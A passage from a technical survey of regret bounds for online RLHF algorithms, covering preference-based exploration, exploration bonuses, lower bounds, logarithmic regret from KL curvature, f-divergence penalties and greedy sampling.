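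The factor e^(2R) is a problem whenever some responses are clearly better than others. If a correct answer beats a wrong one 999 times in 1,000, the reward gap is 6.9 and e^(2R) is already about a million. Xie and colleagues regard this dependence as intrinsic to the Bradley-Terry model and point out that all earlier guarantees had it too.

### Replacing a weak opponent

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, attribute the e^(2R) factor to how the comparisons are chosen. The error in an estimated reward is roughly the error in the predicted preference divided by the slope of the preference curve at the true reward gap. That slope is tiny only when the two responses differ greatly in quality. If the second response always comes from a weak reference policy, a decent response and an excellent one both win nearly every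 time, so the labels hardly distinguish them.

Their algorithm, SE-POPO, consists of an inner loop and an outer loop. The inner loop, called POPO, keeps one opponent policy fixed for T rounds. In each round it compares a response from the current policy with one from the opponent, and then chooses the next policy to maximise

(log-likelihood of the labels) + α · (predicted win rate against the opponent).

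The bonus is now a probability instead of a reward. The proof can therefore bound preference regret, the total loss in win rate against the opponent, without dividing by the slope of the curve. With L again standing for the logarithm of the number of candidate rewards divided by δ, the bound is

preference regret ≤ O(√(dT · log(T/d) · L) + βT · C_KL),

where C_KL is the KL divergence from the reference policy of the policy with the highest plain reward.

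The theorem sets α = ½ · √(d log(T/d)/(TL)), which shrinks as 1/√T. But α multiplies the bonus in a loss whose likelihood term is a sum over all the pairs, and the argument used for VPO implies that such a loss needs a weight that grows as √T. Zhang and colleagues also use a weight that grows as √T in their follow-up. The printed formula seems to suit a loss in which α multiplies the likelihood instead.

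Low preference regret against a weak opponent does not guarantee a high reward. Chen and colleagues prove that if a response's reward exceeds the opponent's by at most 1, it is below the best possible reward by at most 20R times the response's loss in win probability. The outer loop makes the opponent good enough for this bound to apply. It runs POPO about R times, using the policy from each run as the next opponent.

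An idealised example shows why a number of runs proportional to R is enough. Suppose the opponent's reward is 10 below the best, and POPO finds a response whose win rate is within 0.1 of the best response's. That response wins about 90 per cent of its comparisons, so its reward is about 2.2 higher than the opponent's. Using it as the next opponent reduces the gap to 7.8, and further runs reduce it to 5.6, 3.5 and 1.6. At a gap of 1.6, the curve is about 3,000 times as steep as at a gap of 10.

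With this scheme, SE-POPO finds a policy within ε of the best reward from Õ(dR⁷L/ε²) samples. At R = 10, R⁷ is ten million, while the factor e^(4R) in XPO's sample requirement is about 2 × 10¹⁷. Hidden constants rule out an exact comparison, but they are unlikely to offset a difference that large.

Chen and colleagues also tested the choice of opponent on a language model, using DPO without a bonus. After three rounds, the model trained on pairs of responses from its own current policy beat the initial model 91.2 per cent of the time, compared with 89.4 per cent when the second response came from the initial model. The average rewards were much further apart, at −0.02 and −2.63, which shows that training only against the initial model taught the policy little beyond how to beat that model. (The printed table swaps these two averages, which conflicts with the paper's text and main results.)

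One of the theorem's two limiting assumptions is that win probabilities, rather than rewards, are linear in d known features. Chen and colleagues extend the result to a more general complexity measure, but that measure may reintroduce an exponential factor if rewards are linear instead. Zhang and colleagues also bound preference regret but assume linear rewards, and their confidence width contains a factor of about e^S, where S is the largest possible reward gap. At S = 10, this factor is about 22,000.

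SE-POPO's theorem also assumes that β shrinks faster than 1/√T, and it measures success by reward alone. At a fixed β, the term βT · C_KL is linear in T. In the two-response example with a reference probability of 0.001, C_KL is 6.9, so at β = 0.05 this term is about 3,450 over 10,000 rounds. The theorem therefore gives no guarantee for the regularised value at the β values developers use.

### Lower bounds for methods with a bonus

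Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, prove that algorithms with an exploration bonus can also fail for an exponentially long time. In their counterexample for VPO, response A has reward 1, responses B and C have reward 0, and the reference policy picks all three equally often. The calibration policy picks A more than half the time.

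With probability 4/9, the first pair does not contain A. VPO centres rewards under the calibration policy, which mostly picks A, so it can maximise its estimated value by rating B and C much higher than A. The next policy then produces A with probability below e^(−R/β), and comparing B with C can't correct the ratings relative to A. Li and Yan show that for every α > 0 and R/β of at least 3, with probability at least 16 per cent, VPO loses at least 1/2 in every round from the second up to ½ · e^(R/β). That is about 11,000 rounds at R = 1 and β = 0.1.

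The proof does not cover using the reference policy as the calibration policy, which is the natural choice, but VPO can get stuck there too. Suppose that R = 1 and β = 0.1, that the first pair is B and C, which has probability 2/9, and that B wins. The reward function that gives B a reward of 1 and the others 0 fits this label best and also gives the highest value. The next policy then produces B about 99.99 per cent of the time, and it takes some 5,500 rounds on average to get a pair with two different responses. VPO's regret is nearly 1 in each of those rounds, whatever the exploration weight. XPO would soon escape, because the reference policy supplies A in one pair out of three.

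Li and Yan's example against XPO's sampling method uses a bad reference policy. A now has reward 0, B has reward R and C has reward R − 2. The reference policy produces B and C with probability 1/M each, and A otherwise. Both B and C beat A almost every time, so the labels don't show that B is better than C. The optimistic fit assigns both the maximum reward, and the policy splits evenly between them. For β ≤ 1 and M ≤ e^(R/β), with probability at least 1/64, the loss per round stays above 0.01 until round M or round ½ · e^R, whichever comes first. The 0.01 figure is cautious, since at β = 0.05 the loss can be close to 1 because half of the responses are C, whose reward is 2 lower than B's.

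This theorem formalises the weak-opponent problem of Chen and colleagues. It is consistent with XPO's upper bound, which allows for about e^(4R) rounds. For a fixed R, the length of the failure is never exponential in 1/β. SE-POPO is not affected for long, because once its opponent is a mixture of B and C, B beats C 88 per cent of the time.

### A baseline that moves with the policy

Li and Yan's own algorithm updates the opponent in every round. It draws one response from πₜ₋₁ and one from πₜ, and then selects the reward function r that maximises

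(log-likelihood of the labels) + αₜ · (best regularised value under r − average reward of πₜ under r).

The bonus favours responses that might be better than the current policy's, and the next pair tests whether they are. If the current policy mostly produces B in the first example, the bonus increases when we assume a high reward for A, but no longer when we assume a low one.

The theorem covers a bandit with N responses and no prompts. The part of its bound that depends directly on the weight contains the sum of 1/αₜ and the final weight α_T, as in the bound derived earlier for VPO with a growing weight. Without a KL penalty, Li and Yan let αₜ grow as √t and prove a regret bound of order √T, up to logarithms, with only polynomial factors in N and R. Their weight also includes a term N log T, so it still depends on T logarithmically.

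A KL penalty adds another term, because the policy may keep producing a much worse response that the reference policy favours. Consider a pair with a large reward gap, and let ρ be the reference policy's odds for the worse response against the better one. After n comparisons, the labels still allow an estimate in which the worse response wins with a probability of about αR/n. The closed-form policy gives the worse response odds of about ρ times that probability to the power 1/β. Over T rounds, the number of comparisons therefore settles near

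n ≈ Tρ · (αR/n)^(1/β), so that n ≈ (Tρ)^(β/(β+1)) · (αR)^(1/(β+1)).

Balancing this term against the sum of 1/αₜ gives a weight that grows as t^(1/(β+2)) and regret of at most

(τ + M^β · T^((β+1)/(β+2))) · (a polynomial in N, R and log T).

Here M is an upper bound on how strongly the reference policy favours the worse response in any pair where the better one wins with odds of at least τ.

For a small β, the bound grows only slightly faster than √T. At β = 0.05 the exponent is 0.512, which makes the power of T 12 per cent larger than √T at 10,000 rounds. Li and Yan report that the best β for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained with RLHF, was around 0.01 to 0.02, where the difference is smaller still. At β = 1 the exponent is 2/3. The factor M^β also stays small for the reference policy that makes online DPO fail. If M is exp(1/(4β)), M^β is e^(1/4), or 1.28.

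The polynomial in N is a much bigger obstacle for language models because N counts whole responses. The bound contains N², so even a thousand possible responses contribute a factor of a million. XPO's bound depends instead on coverability and the logarithm of the number of policies, both of which can stay moderate even when the number of possible texts is very large.

### Whether removing the exponentials requires a slower rate

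Li and Yan conjecture that no RLHF algorithm can remove the exponential factors without a slower rate in T, where the exponent of T depends on β. XPO's theorem rules this out if the conjecture is read as being only about factors exponential in 1/β. In a bandit with N responses, coverability is at most N, so XPO has regret of order √T with no exponential in 1/β. Li and Yan group XPO with the methods whose bounds are exponential in R/β, but the exponential in its theorem is e^(2R). The conjecture can therefore hold only if it also concerns the reward range.

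SE-POPO's result is compatible with Li and Yan's, although its sample requirement is polynomial in R and grows as 1/ε², which corresponds to a √T rate. SE-POPO's β has to shrink faster than 1/√T, and Li and Yan's exponent of T tends to 1/2 as β approaches zero. At T = 10,000 and β = 0.01, their power of T exceeds √T by about 2 per cent.

In preference games, BENPO uses stronger oracles and has a logarithmic bound that depends on β only through 1/β. The payoff in these games is a win probability, so the algorithm never has to convert preferences into rewards. *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences* (2026) also eliminates the exponential in 1/β, for a different family of preference models, by assuming good coverage. Its bound contains the inverse of a coverage constant instead.

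For the regularised reward at a fixed β, a calculation with two responses shows that some exponential growth in regret is unavoidable. Let β = 1, and suppose that the better response's reward is higher by either 9 or 10, while the reference policy favours the worse response by e^9.5 to one. The best policy then produces the better response 62 per cent of the time if the gap is 10, and 38 per cent if it is 9. A policy that produces it 50 per cent of the time loses about 0.03 per round in both cases, and any other choice loses more in one of them. Telling the two cases apart takes on the order of 100,000 labels, and no sampling rule can find a more informative pair because there are only two responses.

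If the possible gaps are R − 1 and R, and the reference odds rise to match, the wait grows as e^R while the loss per round stays the same. So at a fixed β, no algorithm can have regret that is polynomial in R and sublinear in T for every reference policy. Li and Yan's bound is consistent with this because M^β is e^9.5 in the example. SE-POPO avoids the difficulty by ignoring the penalty. The policy with the highest plain reward always picks the better response, so the algorithm never has to distinguish a gap of 9 from a gap of 10. It is still unknown whether a fixed β forces a rate slower than √T when M is moderate, and Li and Yan do not know whether their exponent is the best possible.

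## Logarithmic regret from the curvature of the KL penalty

When β is fixed, regret can grow as slowly as log T. The proofs for VPO and XPO don't give this rate because they use the KL penalty mainly for its closed-form policy. The penalty also makes the objective curve smoothly around the best policy, so a small error in the reward estimate causes regret in that round proportional to the square of the error.

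### The term that √T proofs discard

The sharper rate was within reach in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, whose theorem for one comparison per round gives the main policy a bound of the form

Regret(T) ≲ w√(dT) − β · Σₜ KL(π⋆ ‖ πₜ).

Here d is the number of features and w is the width of a confidence range, which grows as √(d log T). The subtracted sum comes from an exact formula. Let r be the current reward estimate, let e = r − r⋆ be its error, and let π_r be the best policy for r. On each prompt,

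J(π⋆) − J(π_r) = E[e under π_r] − E[e under π⋆] − β KL(π⋆ ‖ π_r).

A KL divergence is never negative, so dropping the last term still gives a valid bound. *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* identifies this as the step that limits earlier analyses to the √T rate of ordinary bandits.

Keeping the term takes only a little more work. Suppose that e is never larger than ε in size, and write D for KL(π⋆ ‖ π_r). The averages of e under the two policies differ by at most ε times the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, limits that sum to √(2D). The loss is therefore at most

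ε√(2D) − βD.

This expression has a maximum of ε²/(2β), reached when √(2D) = ε/β. At β = 0.05, an error of 0.01 causes a loss of at most 0.001 per round. Without the subtracted term, the same argument gives a bound of 2ε, or 0.02.

The VPO proof loses the same advantage by bounding the shortfall and the overestimate separately. Suppose the best policy picks two responses equally often, β is 0.05, and the estimate is 0.01 too high for one of them. The estimated value of the resulting policy then exceeds its true value by 0.00550, which is the overestimate. The best value under the estimate exceeds the true optimum by 0.00525, so the shortfall is −0.00525 and cancels most of the overestimate, leaving a regret of 0.00025. Doubling the error to 0.02 roughly quadruples the regret, to 0.00098. With no KL penalty, an error of 0.01 can make the policy always choose a response that is nearly 0.01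 worse.

### Why the proof still needs optimism

A bound that depends on the largest error is of little use early in training, when the estimates for untried responses can be badly wrong. The data mainly limit errors on responses that the policy produces, so the proof needs a bound that involves only those errors.

One way to get it is to move gradually from the true reward to the estimate. Let r_s = r⋆ + s·e, where s runs from 0 to 1, and let π_s be the best policy for r_s. The regularised loss of π_s is

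s · E[e under π_s] − β log E[exp(s·e/β) under π⋆].

Differentiating with respect to s cancels everything except (s/β) times the variance of e under π_s. Adding up these changes gives

J(π⋆) − J(π_r) = (1/β) · ∫₀¹ s · Var(e under π_s) ds.

Adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change the policy, and rightly doesn't change the variance either. But the variance still depends on the intermediate policies π_s, from which nobody collects data.

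Optimism solves this problem. If the estimate is never below the true reward, then e is never negative. As s increases, π_s shifts towards responses with larger e, so the average of e² can only rise, and it is highest at s = 1. The variance is at most the average of e², which gives

J(π⋆) − J(π_r) ≤ (1/(2β)) · E[e² under π_r].

The published version has 1/β instead of 1/(2β) because its proof evaluates the derivative at a single intermediate point, whereas the calculation above integrates it.

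The bound fails without optimism. In the two-response example from earlier sections, suppose the estimate gives both responses a reward of 1/2, although the rare one has a reward of 1. The policy then equals the reference policy, which produces the rare response once in 1,000 rounds. The average squared error under this policy is 0.00025, so the formula would allow a loss of only 0.0025, but the true loss is 0.156. Proofs for algorithms without a bonus must handle this case another way.

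### Summing errors and summing squares

After t observations, a typical estimate has an error of about 1/√t. If each round loses an amount proportional to the error, the total grows as

1 + 1/√2 + 1/√3 + … + 1/√T ≈ 2√T.

If each round loses an amount proportional to the squared error, the total grows as

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/T ≈ log T.

At 10,000 rounds, the sum of errors is 199 and the sum of squared errors is 9.8. At a million rounds, they are 1,999 and 14.4. The hundredfold increase in T multiplies the sum of errors by about ten but adds only 4.6 to the sum of squared errors.

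The difference also affects how long it takes to find a good policy. With log T regret, halving the average regret per round takes slightly more than twice as many rounds, compared with four times as many under √T regret.

### KL-UCB and the eluder dimension

KL-UCB, the algorithm in *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, adds a separate bonus to each response's estimated reward. "UCB" stands for upper confidence bound, an estimate raised enough that it is unlikely to be below the true reward. In the main theorem, the algorithm draws one response per round and observes a noisy numerical reward for it instead of a comparison. True rewards lie between 0 and 1. Each round has three steps.

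1. Fit a reward function r̂ to all the observed rewards by least squares.
2. Add a bonus b(x, y) = min{1, w · U(x, y)} to the estimated reward of every response.
3. Use the closed-form best policy for r̂ + b in the next round.

The uncertainty U(x, y) measures how much the candidate reward functions can still disagree about a response after roughly agreeing on the past data. It is the largest value, over pairs of candidates r₁ and r₂ that remain plausible, of

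|r₁(x, y) − r₂(x, y)| / √(λ + Σ (r₁ − r₂)² on past responses),

where λ > 0 keeps the ratio defined before any data arrive. If the algorithm has tried a response often, two candidates that disagree about it also disagree on many past observations, so the denominator is large and U is small.

The eluder dimension d_E is the largest possible sum of the uncertainty terms min(1, U²) over any sequence of T prompts and responses. For K separate options with unrelated rewards, U² is about 1/n for an option tried n times, so d_E is about K log T. For rewards that are linear in d features, d_E is of order d log T, and the min(1, U²) terms play the same role as the novelty scores in the VPO proof. But some simple-looking function classes have a large eluder dimension. For example, if 1,000 candidate functions each reward a different single response, the uncertainty can stay high for almost every new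 response, and d_E is at least about 1,000.

The width w is large enough that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every estimate is within b of the true reward. The optimistic reward r̂ + b is then at least r⋆ and at most r⋆ + 2b. Putting an error of 2b into the quadratic bound gives a loss of at most (2/β) · E[b²] per round, and the sum of b² over the run is of order w² · d_E. With |R| candidate reward functions, this gives

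Regret(T) = O((1/β) · log(|R|T/δ) · d_E).

The same bonus also yields the older √T rate. A proof that uses only the fact that each round loses at most 2E[b] has to sum the bonuses themselves. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, that sum is at most √T times the square root of the sum of their squares, which gives a bound of order w√(T · d_E). This bound and the logarithmic one apply to the same run of the same algorithm and differ only in the analysis.

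The quadratic argument also extends to tasks with H steps, where later states may depend on chance. The proof replaces the best policy with the learned policy one step at a time, and bounds each replacement as if it were a bandit problem. This multiplies the bound by H² but keeps the logarithmic growth in T.

### A bonus that hardly depends on T

In KL-UCB, the horizon T affects only the width w, where w² = 16 log(|R|T/δ), so no weight has to grow as √T. (The theorem gives this expression for w itself, but the rest of the analysis needs it to be w².) With |R| = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, planning for a million rounds instead of 10,000 makes the bonus 11 per cent larger.

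KL-UCB doesn't need a growing weight because its bonus for each response shrinks as data about that response accumulate. VPO applies one weight to all responses, so a large weight keeps distorting rewards that the labels have already determined accurately. By a rough calculation, VPO's bonus still shifts a reward gap by order α/t after t informative labels. The shift is comparable with β or larger for the first α/β rounds, and each of these rounds can add regret of order β where the best policy mixes two responses, for a total of order α. A weight of √T can therefore cause regret of order √T on its own, and no sharper proof would give VPO a logarithmic rate at that weight. It remains open whether a much smaller weight would give one.

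KL-UCB is also easy to turn into an algorithm with an anytime guarantee. T appears in w because the proof divides the failure probability δ equally among T rounds. If round t instead gets the share δ/(t(t + 1)), as in the anytime version of XPO, the squared width becomes

w_t² = 16 log(|R| · t(t + 1)/δ).

Each round's loss depends only on the bonus in that round, and the width never decreases, so the final width is an upper bound for every round. At 10,000 rounds the logarithm rises from 19.1 to 28.3, which raises the bound by 48 per cent. This derivation needs no restarts, so the developer keeps all the data and does not need the fast-growing phases described earlier for log T bounds.

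The algorithm is computationally hard to run on a language model because it would have to find, for each possible response, the pair of plausible reward models that disagree most about it, and then sample from a policy that includes all the resulting bonuses. *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* acknowledges that finding U in every round is a demanding optimisation problem.

### Two regimes for K options

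Ji, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits*, work out nearly the exact growth of regret for the simplest case, in which there are K options and no prompts. The algorithm again observes noisy rewards directly. In their version of KL-UCB, the bonus for an option tried n times is

b = √(2 log(KT/δ)/n),

and the algorithm caps the optimistic reward at 1.

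To see the effect of this bonus in the two-response example, let T = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, and suppose the observed average for the common response stays at its true value of 1/2. Both optimistic rewards equal 1 for the first 103 rounds, so the policy stays at the reference policy. The bonus for the common response then falls, while the rare response, still untried, keeps its optimistic reward of 1. At β = 0.05, the rare response first appears at about round 190 on average, compared with about round 1,000 under the reference policy.

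Ji and colleagues prove the following bounds, shown here without constants and some smaller logarithms.

| Strength of the penalty | Regret of KL-UCB is at most | Worst-case regret of any algorithm is at least |
|---|---|---|
| β ≥ √(K/T) | (K/β) · log² T | (K/β) · log(β²T/K) |
| β ≤ √(K/T) | √(KT log T) | √(KT)/log K |

If β is smaller still, by a factor of log K, the lower bound for a weak penalty improves to √(KT).

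The threshold arises because the quadratic bound is better than the linear one only when reward errors are smaller than about β. If the algorithm divides t rounds among K options, a typical error is √(K/t), which falls below β after K/β² rounds. Regret therefore grows as √t at first, as in an ordinary bandit problem, and more slowly once t passes K/β².

The lower bound for a strong penalty follows the same reasoning. After t rounds, no algorithm can estimate most of the rewards with error below about √(K/t), so it loses about (1/β) · K/t in the next round. Summing this from round K/β² to round T gives (K/β) · log(β²T/K). The difficult part of the proof is making one problem hard at every t, since a problem in which two rewards differ by √(K/t) is hardest at round t but easy later. Ji and colleagues therefore draw the unknown rewards uniformly from an interval, so that a difference of the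 right size is plausible in every round. They also make half of the options uncertain. A strong penalty keeps the policy close to uniform, so a mistake about one option affects only about 1/K of the responses. The factor K therefore appears only if the algorithm can be wrong about many options at once.

For the upper bound, the earlier KL-UCB theorem gives (K²/β) · log² T when applied to K options. Removing the extra factor of K requires counting directly how often the algorithm tries each option. The harmonic sum controls the squared bonuses of the options the algorithm drew, but regret depends on their average under the policy. A standard inequality limits the difference between the two sums to about √T, which is small enough for a √T regret bound but too large for a logarithmic one. Ji and colleagues show that the difference is at most about the square root of the sum itself, so it is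 small because the sum is small.

### The crossover in numbers

With K = 10 and T = 10⁶, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the crossover is at

β = √(10/10⁶) ≈ 0.0032.

At this value of β, K/β and √(KT) are both about 3,160. Zhang and colleagues tried coefficients of 0.01 to 0.1 on language models. These are all larger than this β, so they seem to fall in the logarithmic regime. For example, at β = 0.05, K/β is only 200.

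At a million rounds, log² T is 191, and including the logarithms moves the point where the two upper bounds in the table are equal from β ≈ 0.0032 to β ≈ 0.16. At β = 0.05, the smaller upper bound is √(KT log T), or about 11,800, while the lower bound is about 1,100. The true regret could be anywhere between these figures, even before allowing for constants.

The constants in the proof are larger still. For two options at β = 0.05 and δ = 0.05, the formulas in the appendix give a logarithmic bound of about 374,000 over 10,000 rounds, which is more than the maximum possible regret of 10,000. The √T formula gives about 7,900. The logarithmic bound becomes smaller than the √T bound only after about 140 million rounds, although K/β² is just 800. The algorithm may do far better than these formulas suggest, but at realistic run lengths the √T bound is still the stronger proved guarantee.

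K counts whole responses, as N does in Li and Yan's bound. With a million possible responses and β = 0.05, K/β² is 400 million rounds. For a logarithmic bound to be useful, the rewards would need enough shared structure that a modest eluder dimension could replace K.

A logarithmic bound also covers only regret in the regularised value. Ji and colleagues warn that an algorithm with low regret under a strong penalty may have high regret in plain reward. In the two-response example, a model that stays at the reference policy has a regret of 0.00015 per round at β = 1 and 0.156 at β = 0.05. The stronger penalty makes regret small mostly by making the best policy almost the same as the reference policy, so a better regret bound isn't by itself a reason to raise β.

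### What simulations show

Ji and colleagues ran KL-UCB for a million rounds with four options, a uniform reference policy and rewards of Δ, 2Δ, 0 and 0. They varied Δ and recorded the highest regret across its values at each round. Without a KL penalty, this worst-case regret grew as √T after the first 100 rounds. With a penalty, growth slowed during the run, and a stronger penalty slowed it more. They used β values of 0.2, 0.05, 0.01 and 0.002, for which K/β² is 100, 1,600, 40,000 and a million rounds. The pattern fits the theory, but the curves bend too gradually for us to tell log T from log² T.

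*Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences* reports a similar change for comparisons that need not follow a single reward scale. In its model, each response has d features, and a d × d matrix determines which of two responses is likelier to win. The simulations used 20 responses with five features and 40 responses with ten, and the results are averages over 20 runs of 10,000 rounds each. Regret here adds up the margin by which the best opponent could beat each round's policy. Regret closely followed a log T curve at β = 100 and followed a √T curve at β = 0.001. As β fell from 100 to 0.0001, the final regret first rose in proportion to 1/β and then levelled off, as expected from a bound equal to the smaller of a logarithmic term and a √T term.

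These simulations test the effect of the penalty rather than a bonus, because the main policy was the equilibrium for the current estimate and a separate uniform policy supplied the second response. The clearest logarithmic curve comes from a penalty far stronger than developers use. At β = 100, a difference of 1 in win probability changes the odds between two responses by only 1 per cent, so there is almost nothing to learn.

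The paper also calculates where its two bounds cross. Leaving out the constants for coverage and for the slope of the preference curve, the crossover is at about

β = d² · log(T/d)/√T.

For 10,000 rounds this is 1.9 with five features and 6.9 with ten, and the omitted constants raise both figures. Values between 0.01 and 0.1 are therefore well inside the √T regime. The formula compares two upper bounds, so the regret itself may change at a different value. But the formula agrees with Ji and colleagues' result that more complicated problems need a stronger penalty or a longer run before the logarithmic rate appears.

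### Coverage in place of a bonus

A two-stage method had already used the curvature of the penalty before KL-UCB. Zhao and co-authors first sampled from the reference policy until the reward estimate was roughly right, and then sampled from the policy that this estimate implied. As *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* summarises the result, the method finds a policy within ε of the best regularised value from about

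(C²/β² + 1/(βε)) · log |R|

samples, up to logarithms. The number C measures how well the reference policy covers the responses that matter. The 1/ε growth corresponds to the fast rate, compared with 1/ε² for √T methods.

The term C²/β² accounts for the initial stage, which doesn't get longer when the developer asks for more accuracy. It is the larger term until the error ε falls below β/C², which is only 0.0005 for β = 0.05 and C = 10. C can be arbitrarily large, so the method may take a very long time if the reference policy rarely produces good responses. KL-UCB removes the dependence on C by exploring with a bonus, which requires computing U.

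### Penalties other than KL

The quadratic bound doesn't rely on the exponential form of the KL solution. *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences* proves a version for every strongly convex penalty, meaning one that curves upwards by at least a fixed amount in every direction. Its proof resembles the Pinsker argument above. A wrong estimate can cause a large loss only if it moves the policy far from the best response to that policy, and the penalty limits how far a small error can move the policy. BENPO's proof, however, is specific to the KL penalty.

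*f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* carries out the optimistic argument for a large family of penalties and for Bradley-Terry comparisons. An f-divergence measures the distance between two policies as the average, over responses from π_ref, of f(u), where u = π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) and f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. Choosing f(u) = u log u gives the usual KL penalty. With rewards between 0 and 1, the regret is

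O((C_f/β) · log(|R|T/δ) · d_E),

where d_E now measures uncertainty about reward differences. For a wider range of rewards, the flat ends of the Bradley-Terry curve would again add a factor exponential in that range.

The constant C_f is the largest value that 1/(u · f″(u)) takes for the best policies of the candidate rewards. It measures how sensitive the probability of a response is to its reward.

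| Penalty | f(u) | 1/(u · f″(u)) |
|---|---|---|
| KL, as in standard RLHF | u log u | 1 |
| KL plus chi-squared | u log u + (u − 1)² | 1/(1 + 2u) |
| KL in both directions | u log u − log u | u/(1 + u) |
| Forward KL | −log u | u |

Both mixed penalties have a constant below 1, so their regret bounds are smaller than the one for KL, but the improvement can be tiny. With the chi-squared mixture, a single response whose probability falls to a hundredth of its reference value is enough to raise C_f to 0.98. Forward KL gives a larger bound because its constant is the largest factor by which any of these policies raises the probability of a response.

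In simulations with ten responses and 25 features, both mixed penalties gave smaller gaps to the optimum than plain KL, which agrees with the order of the constants. But each gap is measured against the best policy under its own penalty, so a smaller gap doesn't mean that the model writes better responses.

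## Greedy sampling: regret bounds with no exploration weight

*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* proves that regret can grow as slowly as log T without an exploration bonus. In each round, its algorithm draws one response from the current policy and one from the reference policy, then refits the reward function to all the labels by maximum likelihood. The next policy is the closed-form best policy for that estimated reward.

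This algorithm has no exploration weight or confidence width, so none of its settings depends on T. A developer can stop early or continue past the planned end without retuning, and the regret bound holds at whatever T the run reaches. However, the bound includes a constant that grows exponentially in 1/β.

### Every policy stays within reach of the reference policy

If all candidate rewards lie between 0 and 1, the closed-form rule multiplies a response's reference probability by exp(r/β) and divides it by Z(x). Both exp(r/β) and Z(x) lie between 1 and e^(1/β), so no resulting policy can raise or lower a probability by more than a factor of e^(1/β). This factor is 2.7 at β = 1, 7.4 at β = 0.5 and about 490 million at β = 0.05. Any response that the reference policy can produce keeps some chance of appearing, so the algorithm never entirely stops collecting data about it.

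This property replaces the optimism used in the KL-UCB proof. The quadratic bound on each round's loss involves errors under intermediate policies, but the algorithm collects no data from those policies. The greedy proof replaces an intermediate policy with the current one and multiplies the bound by e^(2/β), because two policies that are each within a factor of e^(1/β) of the reference are within a factor of e^(2/β) of each other. In the two-response example with equal estimates, the uncorrected formula gave a bound of 0.0025, although the true loss was 0.156. The best policy produces the rare response 957 times as often as the current one. Multiplying by 957 raises the bound to 2.4, which is loose but valid.

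For Bradley-Terry labels, the appendix of *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* arrives at

Regret(T) ≤ (4/β) · e^(2/β + 1) · d_E · log(|R|T/δ),

where d_E is the eluder dimension for reward differences. (The theorem in the main text shows only a factor of e^(1/β).) For general preferences, the factor in front of d_E is (4/β) · e^(3/β) · (4e^(6/β)/β² + 1). At β = 1 the two factors are 80 and about 130,000. At β = 0.1 they are about 5 × 10¹⁰ and 2 × 10⁴³.

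The simulations used six responses and linear models at β = 1, with five runs for each method. Under Bradley-Terry labels, greedy sampling had slightly higher total regret than two versions with an exploration bonus, but its regret grew at a similar rate. The result was similar for general preferences, where greedy sampling was compared with a rough approximation of optimism that picked the second response by a small tournament. Greedy sampling also converged at β = 1/2 and β = 1/3. All these values of β are much larger than the 0.01 to 0.1 tried on language models, so the KL penalty was much stronger in the simulations.

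### A random target supplies its own exploration

*Multi-Armed Sampling Problem and the End of Exploration* (Pedramfar and Ravanbakhsh, 2026) studies the same effect in a simpler setting. A learner repeatedly picks one of K options and sees a noisy reward. It aims to match a target policy, which picks each option with probability proportional to the exponential of that option's average reward. One measure of regret is the KL divergence from the learner's policy to this target. Each round's regret in RLHF is β times the same kind of divergence.

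In an ordinary bandit, the ideal policy always picks the best option and produces no data about the others. A learner that has wrongly dismissed an option may therefore never discover its mistake. When the ideal policy is random, it picks every option with some probability, so a learner that follows its own estimates keeps testing them.

The algorithm tries each option a few times and then samples in proportion to the exponentials of the observed averages. If it initially tries each option a suitable multiple of log T times and the noise is bounded, total KL regret grows only as a power of log T. With a single try per option, the bound gains a factor that grows faster than log T but more slowly than any power of T. In an ordinary bandit, trying each option log T times and then committing to the apparent best can give linear regret. Pedramfar and Ravanbakhsh also prove similar bounds for any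 algorithm whose estimates stay within a confidence width of the averages. A learner can therefore add a bonus to the averages, subtract one or do neither, and its regret will still grow nearly as slowly in T as possible.

The advantage shrinks as the penalty weakens. Suppose the reference policy is uniform over ten options and the learner mistakenly rates one of them at 0 and the others at 1. At β = 1 it still picks the option rated 0 in 4 per cent of rounds, but at β = 0.05 it picks it only about twice in ten billion rounds. Pedramfar and Ravanbakhsh show that, as the penalty approaches zero, a suitably scaled version of their regret converges to ordinary bandit regret. A language model also cannot make the initial tries, because it would have to write every possible response once.

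### Averaging over past rounds instead of counting surprises

The greedy bound still contains the eluder dimension, which can be large. Wang and colleagues show that greedy sampling can achieve a bound with log T in place of the eluder dimension.

Any two candidate policies assign each response probabilities that differ by at most a factor of e^(2/β). Past data are therefore informative about every response, and the proof doesn't need to count the responses whose rewards past data predict poorly. The proof for numerical rewards has four steps.

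1. The estimate in round t fits all the past data. Its average squared errors under the past policies therefore add up to at most a constant times L, where L = log(|R|T/δ).
2. There are t − 1 past rounds, so the mean of these errors is at most of order L/(t − 1).
3. The error under any other policy is at most e^(2/β) times as large.
4. The loss in round t is at most 1/β times that error, and adding up 1/(t − 1) over the rounds gives about log T.

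The resulting regret is of order (1/β) · e^(2/β) · L · log T. It now depends on the number of candidate functions only through its logarithm.

The table compares the bounds for the three kinds of feedback. Each entry omits constants and a common factor of L/β, and d is the eluder dimension for that kind of feedback.

| Feedback | Greedy, by averaging | Greedy, by eluder dimension | With a confidence bonus |
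|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical rewards | e^(2/β) · log T | e^(2/β) · d | d |
| Bradley-Terry labels | e^(2/β) · log T | e^(2/β) · d | d |
| General preferences | e^(3/β) · log T | e^(1/β) · d | d |

For general preferences, regret compares each policy with its best opponent, which the algorithm doesn't know. The earlier proof handled this with a term of order e^(9/β)/β³. Wang and colleagues write the loss in terms of the KL divergence between the learned policy and that opponent. They then bound it by (2/β) · e^(1/β) times the squared prediction error on the kind of pairs the algorithm collects. Summing these errors directly gives the entry with d. Averaging over past rounds requires replacing the current policy with earlier ones, which introduces the usual e^(2/β).

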